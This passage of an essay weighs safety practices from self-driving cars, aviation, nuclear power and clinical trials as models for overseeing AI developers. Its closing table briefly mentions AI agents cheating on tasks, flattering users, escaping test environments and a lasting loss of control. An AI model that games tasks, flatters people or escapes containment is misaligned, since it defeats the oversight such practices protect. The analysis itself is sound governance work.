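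The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture for allowing it. The self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. It rarely checked the recordings that would have shown operators looking away from the road, and five months before the crash it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The NTSB also criticised Arizona for overseeing the tests too loosely.

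A borrowed practice, the HAZOP, could have helped. Its guide word "other than" would have led the group to ask about a pedestrian away from a crossing, and the engineers who wrote the software could have answered in minutes. Restoring the second operator would have been even easier than holding a HAZOP.

Waymo's safety staff described the criteria for approving new software for its self-driving cars in a 2025 paper on what they call the absence of unreasonable risk. The criteria cover hardware and software hazards, cybersecurity, the car's performance in staged near-collisions, and the crash risk predicted by simulations. Reviewers assess each version against them before senior managers decide whether to release it. The company also limits where and in what conditions its cars may drive, and it gathers new evidence before widening those limits.

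Even so, road testing can't prove much about deaths. In 2016 the research organisation RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. The same 3/n rule applies when an AI agent completes its test tasks without a failure. Waymo therefore also counts less serious crashes, which are more common. Its researchers reported that over 56.7 million miles its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Waymo's own staff did the comparison, but they published the method, and outsiders can get crash reports from the government.

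The approval process has also missed problems. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars in Austin had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. Cameras on the buses had recorded the incidents, and the federal road safety agency was investigating. Regulators can have a lot of power. In 2023 California suspended the driverless permit of Waymo's competitor Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and the following year Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxi service.

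Waymo's record supports the readers who told Byrnes that developers can make narrower systems reliable, at least under certain conditions. Collisions are easy to recognise, a car in trouble can usually pull over, and the company can choose its streets. It also had time, since Google began the project in 2009 and opened driverless rides to the general public in 2020. A general-purpose agent has no comparable limit on where it operates, but a developer could restrict a particular agent, for example by letting it edit only one company's code without internet access, and approve it for that use alone.

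### Sorting the practices

A developer can start with the practices that need only its own consent and some people who know the equipment. Others need changes, usually because AI has no regulator to enforce them or because they suit only some kinds of harm. Congress or an insurer could provide that enforcement within a few years. The aircraft industry's method of calculating failure risk will probably take longer to carry over, because it needs measured failure rates for a model's parts, which legislation can't provide.

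| Practice | What it depends on | Whether AI has it | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide-word review of a test environment | People who know how the equipment works | Yes, because engineers build the environment | Carries over now |
| Pass marks and a limit on attempts, fixed before testing | Someone outside the training team who logs every attempt | A company can arrange it | Carries over now |
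| A joint committee that protects people who report honest mistakes | Members whom managers can't overrule | A company can arrange it | Carries over now |
| A technical authority that alone grants exceptions | A short list of requirements that people can verify | Yes for containment and shutdown, no for a model's motives | Carries over now, for containment |
| Safety staff on the product team | A harm that also makes the product worse | For cheating on tasks, but not for flattery or harm to outsiders | Needs changing: add independent reviewers for the other harms |
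| Error budgets | Failures that are common, countable and reversible | For some failures | Needs changing: count blocked attempts for the rest |
| Data monitoring committee | A sponsor that can't quietly refuse its advice | No | Needs changing: publish the advice and the company's answer |
| Outside reviewers on site | A regulator or insurer that acts on their findings | Hardly | Needs changing: longer stays, and a public list of refused requests |
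| Release approval like Waymo's | A defined place and set of conditions | Only for agents with narrow permissions | Needs changing: approve each use and set of tools separately |
| A one-in-a-billion failure limit | Known failure rates for parts that fail independently | No | Lacks a necessary condition |
| Delegated certification | A regulator with its own experts and standards | No | Lacks a necessary condition |
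| Inspection by rivals' staff, as at INPO | Companies with few secrets to lose | No | Lacks a necessary condition |
| Waiting for accidents and fixing their causes | Accidents that people survive and can study | For escapes from a test, but not for a lasting loss of control | Lacks a necessary condition for the worst harms |
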